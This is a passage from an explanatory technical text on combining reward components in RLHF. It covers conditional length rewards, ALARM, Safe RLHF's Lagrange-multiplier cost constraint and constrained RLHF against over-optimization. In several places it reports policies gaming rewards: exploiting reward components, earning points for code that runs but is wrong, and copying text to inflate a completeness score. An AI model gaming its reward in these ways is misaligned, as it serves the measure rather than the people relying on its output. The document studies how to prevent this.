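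ALARM did a little better on the scores used in training. Its answers had the highest average holistic score, at 0.617 against 0.608 for the policy trained only on that score, and matched the factuality-only policy's rate of 75.2 per cent correct sentences. The weighted sum was lower on both, at 0.598 and 73.8 per cent. A threshold may therefore reduce the trade-off between two components, but the margins are small and the policy was trained to increase these same scores.

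The policies were T5-large for questions and mT5-base for translation, both with fewer than a billion parameters. Larger models might be better at satisfying both components, or at exploiting them. The judge was also a modest model. Lai and colleagues counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. This removes one known bias but doesn't make the judge better at checking facts.

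### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues use a similar condition to give correctness priority over length. Their policy earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. The table compares the total rewards, where w is the weight of the length reward.

| Answer | Length always rewarded | Length rewarded only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
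| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

In the first version with w = 1, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long right one. The condition removes that reward. A short answer now has an expected reward of p(1 + w), so writing more pays whenever

q ÷ p > 1 + w

Suppose a policy has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem within the length limit and a 50 per cent chance with a longer answer. If every answer within the limit earns the length reward, the longer answer has the higher expected reward only when the weight w is below 0.2. If only correct answers within the limit earn it, that threshold rises to 0.67. Weights of 0.5 and 0.75 then lead to different choices, so adjusting the weight should again change how the policy trades accuracy against length.

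The results on AIME fit this fairly well. The figures are again percentages of answers from the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Each reduction in weight now allows more long answers, although with GDPO most of the change comes between 1.0 and 0.75. Accuracy with GDPO is above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent at every weight. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.3 points is less than one problem. Over five benchmarks with equal weights, the condition raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent and left GRPO's at 68.3. Liu and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between training runs.

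The condition is least effective on problems the policy usually gets wrong. If every answer in a group is wrong, none earns the length reward, so the reward doesn't favour shorter answers. This may be why the GDPO policy in the first row exceeded the limit in 12.3 per cent of its answers on AIME but only 1.4 per cent on the easier MATH benchmark.

Their coding experiment shows that adding a component without such a condition can lower performance on another. The first version of the reward scored the share of tests passed, and rewarded a short answer if it passed every test. The second added a point for any program that ran without errors. With GDPO, this cut the share of programs with such errors from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent on the Taco benchmark and from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent on CodeContests. But the pass rate fell from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent on Taco and hardly changed on CodeContests. A program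 that runs without errors but prints the wrong result still gets the extra point, which may have drawn the policy away from correct solutions. The researchers did not test a version that gave the point only to programs that passed some of the tests.

All the rewards in these experiments are computed. The Rufus-Air recipe combines learned and computed rewards through its conditional length penalty, but its developers report no test of the condition. ALARM's translation experiment adds a grammar check to a learned holistic reward and compares using a threshold with using a plain weighted sum. With gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge, the policy with the threshold won in 52.0 ± 3.1 per cent of cases, a margin too small to show which is better. The grammar check had little effect either way. The average error rate was 1.20 per cent with ALARM, the same as with the holistic reward alone.

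### Safe RLHF: a weight that adjusts itself

A designer may find it easier to name an acceptable level of harm than to say how much helpfulness a unit of harmlessness is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turns such a level into a constraint. It trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness, then trains the policy to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average cost within a limit.

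A limit needs a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. Annotators therefore also labelled every answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss adds a term for each label:

loss = −log σ(C of more harmful − C of less harmful) − log σ(s₁ × C₁) − log σ(s₂ × C₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and each s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The extra terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. In tests on data from all rounds of training, the sign of the cost matched the safety label 86 per cent of the time.

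Separate questions also made the annotators more consistent. On answers from the first round, they agreed 69.0 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 per cent about safety, but only 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. This comparison comes close to the test proposed earlier for judgements of one dimension, and agreement on those judgements was 5 to 7 points higher. A policy trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful but improved far less on harmlessness than one trained with Safe RLHF.

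To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that changes during training. They define the excess cost as

J = average cost + d

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The policy maximizes average helpfulness minus λ × J. After each policy update, the training program adjusts λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also read images, writes the adjustment as

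log of new λ = log λ + α × λ × J

where α sets the speed. If J is positive, the policy is over the limit and λ rises. If J is negative, λ falls, and helpfulness regains influence. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The program estimates J from a moving average of recent costs and divides the policy's combined objective by 1 + λ so that its size stays stable.

Suppose α = 0.1 and λ = 1, which gives helpfulness and cost equal weight. If J is 2, log λ rises by 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22, which gives cost 55 per cent of the weight. If J is −2, λ becomes 0.82 and cost's share falls to 45 per cent.

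The team trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. Human evaluators also preferred the final model, with Elo gains of 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons with the original model. The gain in helpfulness shows that the model did not become safe simply by refusing everything. But before the second and third rounds, the researchers also searched for prompts that made the model fail and added them to the training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the moving weight.

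A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost better isolates the effect of adjusting the weight during training. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the objectives better but fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In the simplest theory, a multiplier that settles at some value should lead to the same policy as using that value as a fixed weight from the start. The advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or the best fixed weight may lie between those the researchers tried.

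### What a limit on the average permits

Dai and colleagues first state the constraint for every answer, then replace it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is clearly harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the stricter definition, which counts each pair of prompt and answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

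Safe RLHF limits the average cost, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it gives no formal assurance about how likely the trained model is to meet that limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this. HC-RLHF requires the policy to meet the limit with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. All of these guarantees apply to the cost model's scores, so they don't cover harm that the cost model misses.

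Nothing in the update rule requires the cost to come from a learned model. Developers could let the policy exceed 4,000 tokens in 5 per cent of its answers and define

J = share of answers over the limit − 0.05

If 30 per cent of answers are too long, J is 0.25 and the weight on length rises. Once the share drops below 5 per cent, the weight starts to fall, and the policy gains nothing from removing the last few long answers. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, the weights were fixed, and the policy kept earning reward for brevity until almost no answer was over the limit.

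Most learned scores have no obvious limit, unlike a token budget. Limits can also be impossible to meet. If developers required that a factuality model find no errors, but the model wrongly flagged a few true sentences in most answers, J would stay positive and λ would keep growing. Dividing by 1 + λ would eventually leave the other components with almost no influence.

### Limits on the rewards themselves

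Constraints can also stop a policy from raising a reward too far. As training raises a reward model's score, the quality it stands for usually improves at first and then declines, a pattern called over-optimization. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that when a reward has several components, each has its own point where the decline begins, and that the correlation between components strongly affects where that point lies. A limit measured for one component alone may therefore be wrong once developers add another.

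Their method asks the policy to reach each turning point and go no further, while staying close to the starting model. In outline, the problem is to

minimize KL(policy ‖ starting model), subject to average Rₖ = θₖ for every component k

where θₖ is the turning point of component k. Each component has its own multiplier, which serves as its weight. In the basic form of such methods, the weight rises while the component is below its target and falls when it is above:

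new weight of k = old weight of k + α × (θₖ − average Rₖ)

When Wu and colleagues trained a policy with all three reward models, its completeness score reached about 0.27. Without the relevance model, the score rose to 0.742 as the policy copied more and more text. If they had instead used a constraint with a target of 0.27 for completeness, the weight on completeness would have started to fall as soon as the score passed the target, and could eventually have become negative, which would penalize further copying.

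Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each component within its useful range improved performance on a separate evaluation measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reruns the method with a single learned reward model, describes the original components as several rule-based rewards. Over-optimization is thus a problem for computed metrics as well as learned reward models.

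Finding the turning points is the hard part. In the 2025 rerun, the researchers trained policies to maximize the reward model with no drift penalty and plotted each policy's quality according to a second, more trusted "gold" model. They repeated this several times and chose the most cautious turning point. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a method for finding the turning points within a single run. It saves computation but still needs a trusted measure of quality. If that measure favours long answers, as many reward models do, the estimated turning point for completeness will be too high, and the constraint will permit the padding it was meant to prevent.
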